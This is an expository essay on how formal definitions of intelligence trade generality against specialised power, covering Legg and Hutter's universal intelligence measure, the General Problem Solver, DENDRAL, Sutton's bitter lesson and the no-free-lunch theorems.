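# General and Specialised Intelligence: Why Formal Definitions Pull in Two Directions

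## What a formal definition of intelligence has to settle

In everyday use, intelligence is whatever lets a person, an animal or a machine learn, solve problems and reach its goals. Psychologists have tested for it for more than a century and computer scientists have spent decades trying to build it, but neither group has agreed on a definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains some seventy from dictionaries, psychologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI). Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, still found none that the field widely accepts.

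A formal definition replaces the everyday word with something exact enough to calculate with. Chen takes the standard for such replacements from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. The new concept may differ from the old one. For example, zoologists' "fish" excludes whales, which the older word included. Strictly speaking, the new concept can only be more or less satisfactory, not right or wrong. For Carnap, a satisfactory concept was exact, simple, useful for stating general laws, and close enough to ordinary use. So a definition of intelligence can be exact and still be poor, and most of the argument is about what it counts as intelligence.

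### Goals, environments and learning

Much of the formal work draws on two broad phrases. One is the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's description of intelligence as the ability "to achieve complex goals in a complex environment". *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* (Goertzel, 2002) credits the phrase to his 1993 book, *Structure of Intelligence*, though that book's introduction has a more formal wording, the ability "to optimize complex functions of unpredictable environments". Goertzel explains that, all else equal, a system is more intelligent if the goals it can achieve have greater total complexity and if it achieves them in more complex environments.

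The other phrase is Legg and Hutter's own. They found three features common to the seventy definitions they had collected: an individual dealing with its surroundings, a goal at which it can succeed or fail, and an ability to adapt when goals and surroundings change. They combined these into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The two phrases differ in emphasis, so reaching one very hard goal in one very complicated setting counts for a good deal under Goertzel's but rather little under theirs.

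Many psychologists instead treat learning as central to intelligence. H. Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity". In 1921 Colvin, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, also equated it with the capacity to learn, and saw that this created a problem for testing. Vocabulary and arithmetic tests measure what a person has already learned, so they reveal the ability to learn only if everyone who takes them has had the same opportunity to learn the material.

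In *Universal Intelligence*, which presents their formal definition, Legg and Hutter (2007) ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult to show where definitions disagree. The child learns fast and adapts easily, while the adult knows more and avoids mistakes that the child will make. They trace the disagreement to time scale. Handling a hard problem immediately depends largely on experience, while handling it eventually may only require trying every possible answer. They place intelligence between these two, as learning to cope as quickly as the problem allows.

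### A game with two coins

Legg and Hutter make their phrase exact by using a framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose them. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, and it supplies the agent's observations and rewards. A reward is a number that measures how good the agent's present situation is. Rewards guide the agent as food guides a dog in training, since a dog can't be instructed in words. Because the environment determines when rewards arrive, it also sets the task. Chess is one environment, for example, and a maze is another.

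Their example is the Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will show heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the reward is a dollar or zero.

With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time. Now suppose a second pair, bent so that each coin lands heads four times in five. Two heads then come up in 64 rounds out of a hundred, and one head in 32. An agent's value in an environment, written V, is the total reward it can expect there. Over a hundred rounds, three policies have these values:

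| Policy | Fair coins | Bent coins |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess one head | $50 | $32 |
| Always guess two heads | $25 | $64 |
| Start with one, count the heads, switch if the coins look bent | just under $50 | just under $64 |

Which of the two fixed guesses is the better policy overall depends on how much each pair of coins counts, as well as on the figures in the table. If both pairs count equally, "always two" wins by $44.50 to $41. If the fair pair counts three times as much as the bent pair, "always one" wins by $45.50 to $34.75. The weighting is the set of numbers that fix how much each environment, here each pair of coins, counts towards the overall score. People call it a prior when they read these numbers as the probabilities that the agent will meet each environment.

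The counting policy beats both fixed guesses under either weighting. It would lose only if nearly all the weight were on a single pair of coins. The fixed guess that suits that pair would then do slightly better, because it spends no rounds learning which guess suits the pair.

Value also depends on how long the game lasts. Legg and Hutter compare two agents. One quickly learns to earn 0.9 per round. The other explores for eighty rounds, earning an average of 0.2, then earns 1.0 per round. After a hundred rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but the explorer draws level at round 640 and leads from then on. Ranking the two therefore requires either a fixed game length or a rule for weighing early rewards against late ones.

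### Kasparov and Deep Blue

In 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Legg and Hutter ask what would happen if someone changed the rules. Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. Deep Blue is a specialist, a system that does well on a small set of tasks and poorly on others. In the terms of the coin game, it has a very high value in one environment and a low value in nearly all others. Kasparov's competence has more breadth, meaning that it is spread more evenly across tasks, regardless of how well he does on any one of them.

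Goertzel had made much the same complaint in *Structure of Intelligence*. He granted that programs could play championship chess and diagnose diseases, but noted that no machine of the time could walk through the streets of New York, which rats manage with little difficulty. He thought chess programs succeeded because their surroundings are so predictable, with a small number of pieces in a limited number of arrangements.

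The contrast between Kasparov and Deep Blue captures what most people mean by "general", but it only shows breadth across similar tasks. Chess with altered rules is still a board game against an opponent, and Kasparov would bring to it decades of practice at something very similar. A formal definition has to stipulate how wide the range of tasks should be.

### Three choices

Any definition of this kind must specify which problems count, how much weight each one gets, and what knowledge and computation a system may use to solve them.

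A formal definition of intelligence first has to settle the range of problems it covers. Legg and Hutter include every computable environment, meaning every one whose probabilities a program could work out, and their measure is universal in this strict sense. They also consider the widest choice, which is every environment that any probability rule could describe, but reject it. Some of those environments have no finite description, so no computer could run them, and most have hardly any structure for an agent to learn.

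That set is still infinite. Besides chess and coin games, it includes games that reward right guesses, games that reward wrong ones, and games whose rules reverse after a million rounds. A habit that earns rewards in one game loses them in another. A finite system can't prepare for them all, and if the odd games count for much, its score has little to do with anything people have meant by intelligence.

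A narrow definition avoids this problem but creates another. The psychologist Edwin Boring gave the narrowest one in 1923, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*: "Intelligence is what the tests test." He admitted that this was narrow but defended it as the only rigorous place to start. It works tolerably well for people, because nobody's mind is merely a set of routines for answering test questions, but a machine may be just that. Legg and Hutter point out that a program made of separate procedures for number series, shape patterns and verbal analogies could earn a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else. Adding more tests doesn't obviously help, since a programmer can add more procedures.

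AI researchers still disagree about how to assess generality. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) identifies two assumptions in AI testing, that a system should do well across a broad range of tasks and that some fixed set of tasks can reliably stand for intelligence. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, describes a similar dispute over how to grade generality. In 2023, Morris and colleagues classified systems as narrow or general, and wanted the tasks to have some real-world value. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that two grades were too few and proposed five, based on the range of tasks a system has mastered. Both schemes require someone to decide beforehand which tasks to include.

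A formal definition also has to settle how much each task counts. Equal weights are possible with a finite list of tasks, but they are no more neutral than the list. A test with ten vocabulary questions and two spatial ones favours people who read a lot, even if every question counts equally. With infinitely many environments, weights can't be equal, because any fixed weight above zero adds up to infinity and a weight of zero leaves no score. The definition therefore has to specify which environments count for more.

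The remaining choice is whether to limit built-in knowledge, which is everything a system has before it meets a task. If the definition sets no limit and the set of problems is finite, a large enough table of stored answers gets a perfect score. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine, which converses by looking up every reply. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. If a system performs well across a huge range of environments, they don't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. Those who do care have to measure what the system knew at the start, which is Colvin's difficulty again. François Chollet's 2019 definition, for example, measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills given what it started with.

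People also disagree about whether a definition should mention limits on computation. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Pei Wang both included limited resources in their definitions. Legg and Hutter call this addition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that a definition need not mention limits if they are an unavoidable part of reality, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that no one would think a rat with human abilities was more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller.

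Leaving computing resources out of the definition is persuasive as a point about what the word "intelligence" means. But Goertzel shows that with unlimited computing power, an intelligent machine could be designed in a few hundred lines of code. At every moment, it would search all programs up to some enormous size for a simple one that would have achieved its goals in the past, then run that program. No physical computer could carry out this search for any but the simplest goals and environments. Under a definition that ignores computing resources, the top-scoring system can therefore be one that nobody can build. Such a definition also doesn't explain why existing systems, including brains, rely on shortcuts suited to their environments.

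### Simplicity as program length

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight than complicated ones because intelligence tests already rely on people's preference for simpler rules. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k from 1 to 4, but its next number is 58. A definition that relies on a preference for simpler rules needs an exact meaning for "simpler".

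Kolmogorov complexity supplies one. The complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Here p is a program and U is the computer that runs it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity despite its length, because a very short program can print a zero, repeat a trillion times and stop. A trillion coin tosses, written as zeros and ones, almost certainly have no such program. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. For the rest, the shortest program does little more than contain the string and print it.

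An environment's complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. Chess takes a longer program to describe than the Two Coins Game. In the formula for universal intelligence, each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

The computer U in the definition is the reference machine, the universal computer or programming language used to measure program length. The choice of machine seems to matter little, because a program for one machine will run on another with a translator. Changing machines therefore raises any complexity by at most the translator's length. A thousand-bit translator is negligible compared with a trillion random bits.

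The measured complexity of a short string such as 01101 may depend entirely on the choice of programming language. One language might have a single command for printing it, while another needs a program hundreds of bits long. The same is true of simple environments, which carry most of the weight in the definition. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so a difference of ten bits changes it by a factor of 1,024.

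Legg and Hutter concede that the choice of reference machine can change how two agents rank. They suggest using only very simple machines, expect the effect to be minor for highly capable agents, and acknowledge that nobody has found an elegant solution. Goertzel (2002) had already complained, in a short mailing-list message titled *intelligence*, that formal measures of complexity rely on "slippery things like Universal Turing Machines", the idealised computers that can run any program.

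Another obstacle to using K in a test is that no program can calculate it for every string, so a working test needs a substitute. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) objects that definitions of this type favour simple tasks without naming a concrete, computable family of tasks with an explicit scale of difficulty. Its own family consists of small worlds governed by combinations of rules, and the difficulty depends on how many rules, and which ones, the experimenters hold back. This makes generalisation measurable, but only within worlds made from the rules they chose.

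## The General Problem Solver and the trade-off between generality and power

Half a century before Legg and Hutter published their formula, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon tried to build a general problem-solving program. Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* dates from December 1958. The General Problem Solver, or GPS, kept its method separate from the facts about each problem, so that the same method could prove a theorem or solve a puzzle about getting missionaries across a river.

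### Means-ends analysis

GPS describes a problem in terms of states and operators. A state is one arrangement of whatever the problem is about, such as a position in a maze. An operator is an action that turns one state into another, and most operators have conditions. For example, moving between two points in a maze requires a path between them. Solving the problem means finding a sequence of operators that leads from the starting state to the goal.

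Most problems have too many possible sequences of operators to try them all, so GPS chose operators by means-ends analysis. It compared the present state with the goal, picked out the most important difference, and looked in a table for an operator that reduces that kind of difference. If the operator's conditions held, GPS applied it. Otherwise, meeting those conditions became a subgoal, which GPS tried to reach in the same way.

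Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, repeats an everyday example from Newell and Simon. A parent wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the parent's current situation and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but no one there knows that the parent wants one. This second difference is one of communication, and a telephone reduces it.

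The Tower of Hanoi puzzle illustrates the method. Three discs are stacked on peg A, with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to get them all to peg C. The player may move only one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The operators are moves of a disc from one peg to another. The differences are discs on the wrong peg, and the most important difference is the largest misplaced disc.

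GPS starts with the goal of moving the large disc to C. The medium disc is in the way and has to go to B, because C must stay clear for the large disc. The small disc is on top of the medium disc and can't go to B, because the medium disc has to go there. So the first move is to put the small disc on C temporarily.

| Move | Disc | Pegs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | A to C | Frees the medium disc |
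| 2 | Medium | A to B | Frees the large disc |
| 3 | Small | C to B | Clears C for the large disc |
| 4 | Large | A to C | Removes the biggest difference |
| 5 | Small | B to A | Frees the medium disc |
| 6 | Medium | B to C | Removes the biggest remaining difference |
| 7 | Small | A to C | Removes the last difference |

The three-disc Tower of Hanoi takes at least seven moves. The third move takes the small disc off the peg where it has to finish, so a program that accepted only moves towards the goal could not make it. GPS makes the move because it serves a subgoal. Anderson notes that people dislike such detours, but they also set subgoals much as GPS does. He thinks means-ends analysis is innate in humans and other primates.

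### What GPS had to be given

The fullest test of the program's range is in Ernst and Newell's book *GPS* (1969), which applied it to eleven tasks. Seven were puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, missionaries and cannibals, a father and two sons crossing a river, measuring water with jugs, turning over three coins, a monkey reaching for bananas, and the bridges of Königsberg, which has no solution. The others were completing a series of letters, parsing a sentence, integrating a mathematical expression and proving a theorem in logic. The tasks were remarkably varied for one program, but the instances were mostly easy. James Slagle's SAINT, a 1961 program that only did integration, could already solve most of the questions he took from university calculus examinations.

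GPS couldn't read a puzzle and set to work. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, lists what someone had to supply for each new task:

- a description of the goal, or a test for having reached it
- a vocabulary for describing states
- the operators, with the conditions for using them
- the possible differences between states, with tests for detecting them
- the table connecting each difference to the operators that reduce it

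Much of the insight needed for the Tower of Hanoi is in the fourth item. Someone who sees that the large disc matters most has nearly solved the puzzle. If the small disc counted as most important, GPS would put it on C and then have no good reason to move it off again. GPS used the same method in all eleven tasks, but people had worked out different knowledge to build in for each one.

Simon grants that much of the effort in solving a problem goes into giving it structure, which people did for GPS. But he and Newell argued that the work left to GPS was more than clerical. People find later Tower of Hanoi puzzles hard, even though the description they used for the first would serve for all of them. If structuring were the only hard part, only the first puzzle would be a problem.

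Simon's example of a task without such a description is designing a house. The architect starts with no definite test for a good design and no complete list of materials or shapes, and may think of new ones at any stage. Simon expected existing kinds of program to handle this by structuring the problem piece by piece, but GPS could not do so.

### Newell's trade-off

In a 1969 paper on ill-structured problems, Newell proposed that there is "an inverse relationship between the generality of a method and its power". Generality here is the range of problems a method applies to, and power is how often and how efficiently it solves them. Newell reasoned that a method can exploit an extra condition in the statement of a problem only if the method is limited to problems that meet that condition.

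Newell called methods that assume very little, such as means-ends analysis, "weak methods". The weakest is generate-and-test, which proposes candidates one after another and checks each. *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods* describes his larger ambition as a theory in which every problem-solving method improves on generate-and-test.

An extra condition can greatly shorten a search. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, with ten options at each step. There are then 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, possible paths. If someone who knows the subject has a rule that excludes all but two options at each step, only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, paths remain. A computer that checks a million paths a second needs nearly three hours to check them all without the rule and about a thousandth of a second with it. If the solution takes twenty steps, the computer needs about three million years without the rule and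 about one second with it.

The rule gives up generality. It is useless outside its subject, and may be worse than useless, since the options it discards there might include the only ones that work. The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s formalised a related idea. Newell's version is an observation about methods that people had found worth using. It has obvious exceptions if taken as a law, since a narrow method can also be a bad one.

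The claimed trade-off between generality and power also applies to single methods, and a system can contain many of them. The best example of such a system is a program that worked on chemistry.

### DENDRAL

DENDRAL, a program that a Stanford group began in 1965, worked out the structure of molecules. Its main evidence came from a mass spectrometer, which breaks up a sample with an electron beam and records the weights of the fragments. In *On Generality and Problem Solving*, Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg (1971) describe trying to make the program general and having to scale back that aim.

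The general version used generate-and-test. One part listed every chemically plausible way of joining the atoms in a formula. Another used the theory of mass spectrometry to predict each candidate's spectrum and compared it with the measured spectrum. In principle, this method could handle any molecule the program covered, which in the paper meant molecules without rings.

The program worked tolerably for small amino acids, helped by a crude version of the theory that discarded candidates early. Threonine's atoms fit together in 1,758 ways, of which 238 are chemically stable. The program considered two and ranked the right one first. For leucine it was left with 288 candidates, and the right one tied for second. On larger molecules the lists of candidates grew too long and each test took too much computation.

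Feigenbaum and colleagues first tried consulting the full theory while the program was assembling each candidate. This failed because the theory was too slow to consult so often, and because it was most informative about the ends of a molecule, while the program built outwards from the middle.

The program succeeded using a set of rules for each chemical family. Ketones, for example, leave a pair of peaks in the spectrum whose masses add up to the molecule's mass plus 28. With such rules, the program could determine the molecule's core before it started to search. For the ketone 3-nonanone, the rules cut 1,936 possible structures to seven, and the program ranked the correct one first.

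Amines are a harder family, and one of them has 14,715,813 possible structures. The rules for reading its mass spectrum left 1,284,792, and the rules for a second instrument, which shows how many methyl groups a molecule contains, reduced that to one. The final reduction therefore required both extra data and knowledge of how to use them. Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that the program was up to 30,000 times faster on amines with the specialised rules than with its most general methods. In families for which it had no rules, it performed "as a novice, or worse".

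A 1969 memo by Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, had already attributed much of DENDRAL's power to the amount of chemistry in it. Feigenbaum generalised this, arguing that competence comes mainly from knowledge of the subject and much less from skill at inference. He later called the 1971 paper the first publication of the generalisation "knowledge is power". Others were coming to a similar view of GPS and its relatives. Sacerdoti, in *Automatic Problem Solving*, judged weak methods insufficient in practice for problems of any significant complexity.

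If a system's competence comes from knowledge of one subject, it isn't obvious how any system could be competent at many. The answer at the time was the "big switch" hypothesis, which held that a general problem solver is a collection of specialists with a switch for choosing between them. Its supporters thought people were like this too, since a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist. Feigenbaum and colleagues partly adopted this hypothesis. DENDRAL had a switch, but its default setting called general methods when no specialist was available, and they thought this might be the most important position on the switch.

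The DENDRAL researchers had also begun to automate the production of specialist programs. Another program derived the rules for a whole family of compounds from the general theory of mass spectrometry, replacing long sessions with an expert chemist. Looking back on the project in *DENDRAL*, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) write that its route to generality was to use detailed knowledge of the task and automate the work of acquiring it.

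### Generality from more knowledge

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) argued that a program needs to know a great deal about its world to perform a complex task well. They extended this knowledge principle beyond expert tasks. The expert programs of the day failed badly on anything unexpected, which Lenat and Feigenbaum attributed to knowing too little outside their specialities. They called this the breadth hypothesis. When a person's expertise runs out, the person falls back on increasingly general knowledge or finds an analogy in a distant subject, so they argued that flexibility also comes mostly from knowing more.

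Douglas Lenat had started to test the idea in 1984 with Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, including facts so obvious that no encyclopedia states them, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. The plan was for people to enter knowledge until the program had enough to learn the rest by reading. Lenat's team entered millions of statements over the following decades, but Cyc never reached that point.

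### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use more and more computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. In his account, researchers keep building their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search or learning instead. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

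The speech case goes back to a competition that the US defence research agency ran in the 1970s. Suppes (1985), in *Some General Remarks on the Cognitive Sciences*, describes it as a contest between the brute computational force of a program called HARPY and a knowledge-based approach. HARPY won, but it also relied on built-in knowledge. Its designers had compiled the permitted sentences and the pronunciations of the words into one large network, which the program searched by brute force. Deep Blue, Sutton's chess case, also combined the two. It examined some 200 million positions a second, but scored them with a formula covering about 8,000 features, many of which its designers had chosen and tuned.

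Sutton's lesson contradicts the programme behind Cyc, and the record so far favours Sutton. It is much less clear that the lesson contradicts Newell, because Newell compared methods given the same computation, while Sutton's argument is about what happens as computation grows. The rule cuts the ten-step search above by a factor of almost ten million. If computers double in speed every two years, brute force needs about 46 years to make up that difference, or about 93 for a twenty-step search. Faster search alone often won't close such a gap, but learning can, because a system that learns may find the rule itself.

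The lesson is also consistent with the claim that competence depends on knowledge. A network that has learned to play Go well holds an enormous amount of information about Go. Sutton objects to people putting that information there by hand. The DENDRAL group had also wanted to stop writing in knowledge by hand, although their automatic rule-writer still started from a theory that chemists had supplied. Even the systems Sutton favours contain some human design. In a reply, the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that image-recognition networks rely on a structure people devised to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture.

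"General" can also describe either a method or the system it produces. Sutton means the method, and a general method doesn't necessarily produce a general system. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning procedure for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but the company trained a separate network for each game, so each network was specialised.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and architecture

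The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had debated much the same issues in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Their main subject was whether a single AI project could suddenly outstrip the rest of the world. The answer depends largely on what intelligence consists of. If it is mostly content, meaning a large collection of separate facts, skills and tools, any one project can add only a little at a time. If it is mostly a compact architecture, one group might find the missing piece and pull far ahead.

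In a post called *I Heart CYC*, Hanson endorsed Lenat's view that architecture is overrated and that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. This fitted his account of economic growth, in which large gains usually come from many small innovations in many places.

Yudkowsky had given his objection to hand-entered knowledge a year earlier, in a parable called *Artificial Addition*. Engineers want to build a machine that adds but don't understand addition, so they enter sums one by one. The machine fails on every sum they left out, and they conclude that it needs more facts. It needs a million entries to cover numbers below a thousand, whereas the procedure taught in primary school fits on an index card and works for every number. In the 2008 exchange he also appealed to evolution. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzees' and the two lineages separated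 recently, so a fairly small change in design seems to have made a very large difference in ability.

Neither argument is decisive. Addition has a compact procedure, but running a company or diagnosing an illness may not. The comparison with chimpanzees is better evidence, though a defender of content can attribute the difference to our ability to pass on what others have learned. A human who grew up without inherited culture would be much less impressive.

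Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the question in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for the importance of architecture, since a fairly simple design had succeeded without centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson replied that success at one well-defined game is little evidence of how complicated a system must be to do well across a very wide range of tasks.

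Large language models have since shown wide competence without settling the matter. The program that defines and trains one can be quite short, as Yudkowsky's side would expect. But it can do almost nothing before training, and its abilities afterwards depend on billions of learned numbers and a large part of everything people have written.

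## The no-free-lunch theorems and averaging over all problems

In the 1990s David Wolpert and others proved theorems that look like a stricter version of Newell's trade-off between generality and power. If every possible problem of a given kind counts equally, every method does exactly as well on average as every other, including random guessing. A method that gains on some problems loses as much on the rest, hence the name "no free lunch". People have cited the theorems to argue that each kind of problem needs its own specialised method, and even that artificial general intelligence is a confused goal.

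### Learning from examples

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, studied learning from labelled examples. An unknown function gives a label to each of a finite number of inputs, such as "spam" or "not spam" to each possible email. A learner sees the labels of some inputs and predicts the others. Wolpert proved that if every possible function counts equally, all learners have the same average error in these predictions, which is one half when there are two labels.

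An example with three inputs and the labels 0 and 1 shows why. There are eight possible functions, and we can write each one as a string of three labels, so 001 labels the third input 1 and the others 0. A learner sees the first two labels and predicts the third. One rule, "same again", repeats the label if the first two agree and predicts 0 if they differ. The opposite rule always makes the other prediction.

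| Labels seen | Functions that fit | "Same again" is right for | The opposite is right for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000, 001 | 000 | 001 |
| 1, 1 | 110, 111 | 111 | 110 |
| 0, 1 | 010, 011 | 010 | 011 |
| 1, 0 | 100, 101 | 100 | 101 |

Two functions fit each pair of seen labels. They differ only in the third label, so any prediction of that label is right for one and wrong for the other. There are four possible pairs, so every rule is right for exactly four of the eight functions. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) generalise this count in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With n inputs, k labels and m inputs already seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data, and exactly one in k of them agrees with any given prediction about an unseen input.

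The result holds only if errors on seen inputs are ignored, because otherwise a learner that remembers the labels it has seen would beat one that forgets them. It also requires each prediction to count as simply right or wrong. If the error were the square of the distance from the true label, always predicting ½ would give an error of 0.25 each time, while predicting 0 or 1 would give an average error of 0.5.

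The most important condition is the equal weighting. Suppose the constant functions, 000 and 111, count 3 each and the other six count 1 each, for a total of 12. "Same again" now scores 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8 out of 12, and its opposite scores 4. Under these weights, two matching labels are evidence about the third. Not every uneven weighting favours one rule over another. If 000 and 001 count 3 each and the others count 1 each, every rule scores 6 out of 12, because 0 and 1 are still equally likely as the third label, whatever the first two are.

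Wolpert's best-known example compares two ways of choosing between learners. Cross-validation trains several learners on part of the data, tests them on the rest and keeps the one with the fewest errors, while "anti-cross-validation" keeps the one with the most. Averaged over all possible functions with equal weights, the two methods do equally well. Wolpert's claim was that no one can prove cross-validation is better without assuming that some functions are likelier than others, though he didn't think the two were equally good in practice.

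### Searching for the best option

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search. A function f assigns a cost to each of a finite number of options. A search algorithm examines options one at a time, and can use the costs it has found to decide where to look next. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

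where both sums run over all possible functions f, and d is the sequence of costs found in the first m evaluations. Every sequence of results is therefore equally common for both algorithms. Someone looking for the highest point does no better on average by climbing than by descending.

The theorem counts only evaluations of new options, not repeat evaluations or computing time. If repeats counted, an algorithm that kept re-examining old options would do worse merely because it wasted evaluations.

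Wolpert and Macready accepted that the problems people face are never a uniform sample of all functions. But they argued that structure in the problems justifies choosing a particular algorithm only if someone knows what the structure is and has built it into the algorithm. Performance depends on how well an algorithm is "aligned" with its problems. They thought that years of research on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, had produced this alignment. The chemistry rules in DENDRAL are another example.

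### Agents that all get the same score

An intelligent agent also affects what happens to it next, which neither theorem allows for. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, covered this case by replacing the infinite set of environments in Legg and Hutter's measure with finite machines. A machine's state and the agent's action determine the next observation, reward and state. Machines with the same number of states count equally, and no machine ever returns to an earlier state. Hibbard proved that every agent then gets the same intelligence score, which is the average of the possible rewards, or one half if the rewards are 0 and 1.

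The proof pairs up machines. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 when the agent presses the left button in state 7. The set also contains a twin that gives 0 there and is otherwise identical. An agent can't tell the twins apart before it presses the button, so at any given step it is equally likely to press it in both. The same pairing works for every state and action, so at each step every reward is equally likely. The proof depends on machines never returning to earlier states, because otherwise an agent that had found a reward could go back for more.

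Hibbard found the ban on repeated states plausible, since the second law of thermodynamics implies that the universe never exactly repeats itself. He objected to the equal weights, under which an environment's past carries no information about its future. He suggested using environments written as programs of limited length in an ordinary programming language. The programs would work with numbers, so similar situations would tend to have similar results. The limits on length also address another problem he had found, that a specially chosen reference machine can put half the weight on one environment.

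Hibbard's result matters for any definition based on success in "a wide range of environments". The most inclusive reading of that phrase counts all environments of a given size equally, and the resulting measure gives a person and a random number generator the same score.

### Whether equal weights are neutral

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, argue that weighting all functions equally is a strong assumption rather than a neutral starting point. It is equivalent to assuming that a fair coin toss decided each label. Under that assumption, no amount of data is evidence about the next case, so all learners perform equally well on average.

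Wolpert answered that anyone who rejects equal weights must choose others, and that as many weightings favour learner A over learner B as the reverse. Averaging over all weightings therefore produces a tie again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this second average needs a justification as much as the first did, and that Wolpert never supplied one. Their reply seems right, though it doesn't prove that any other weighting is correct.

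Experience can't prove it either. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same counting argument to whole sequences of problems. If all sequences are equally likely, the problems a learner has already met are no evidence about the next one. They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Each creature has a built-in function that turns any of 19 inputs into one of 19 outputs, and it survives the day only if its output equals that day's input. If every function is equally common at the start, the creatures that survive three days have three correct answers built in, but a new input on the fourth day still kills 18 out of 19 of them. Selection can produce creatures that generalise only if functions that generalise are more common from the start. Ebtekar and colleagues think this was probably true of early life, because molecules form simple circuits more readily than complicated ones.

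Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker theorem that does not require averaging over all problems. Every learner that uses only data does badly in some situation where another learner does well. For example, "same again" does badly on the function 001, while another learner does well on it. Every such learner must therefore have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to expect some patterns over others.

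But many standard methods don't use only data. The user also supplies a model, for example a list of candidate rules, and the method picks the rule with the fewest errors on the data. If the examples are independent draws from one source, the chosen rule's expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

√(ln N / 2n)

for N candidates and n examples. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, the difference is less than two percentage points. Picking the rule with the most errors leads, by the same mathematics, to nearly the worst candidate. So one method is clearly better than the other, relative to a given list. This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem because, if the labels are coin tosses, the best and worst candidates are about equally bad.

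The guarantee is only as useful as the list of models. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that justifying the list leads back to the problem of induction, which David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. They also acknowledge that method and model are hard to separate in deep neural networks. Their answer works well for a statistician who understands the subject, but a generally intelligent system would have to find its own models.

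### Giving simple functions more weight

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, defend a single weighting for all subjects. They point out that if all functions get equal weight, tomorrow's sky is as likely to be green as blue, even after a thousand years of blue skies. They instead give more weight to functions with shorter programs, much as Legg and Hutter do with environments.

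Lattimore and Hutter first prove that some learner beats chance when functions with shorter programs get more weight. The proof resembles the three-input example. A function that labels everything 1 has a very short program, so it keeps a fixed share of the weight however many inputs there are. A function with a single exception needs a longer program to specify where the exception is. A learner that has seen only 1s should therefore predict another 1. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny.

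Their other, stronger result concerns a learner that always picks the simplest function that fits the data. If the true function has complexity K and the learner has seen s labels out of a much larger number, it gets at most a fraction of about 2K/s of the rest wrong. For a function with a 5,000-bit program and a million examples, that is about 1 per cent. The function can come from any subject, as long as it has a short program.

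The examples need to be well spread. Suppose the inputs are the sixteen strings from 0000 to 1111 and the label is the first digit. A learner trained on only the first eight strings gets only 0s as labels, so it predicts 0 for the rest and is wrong every time. A random selection would very probably have revealed the rule. The larger problem is that no program can carry out the method exactly, because none can calculate K for every function.

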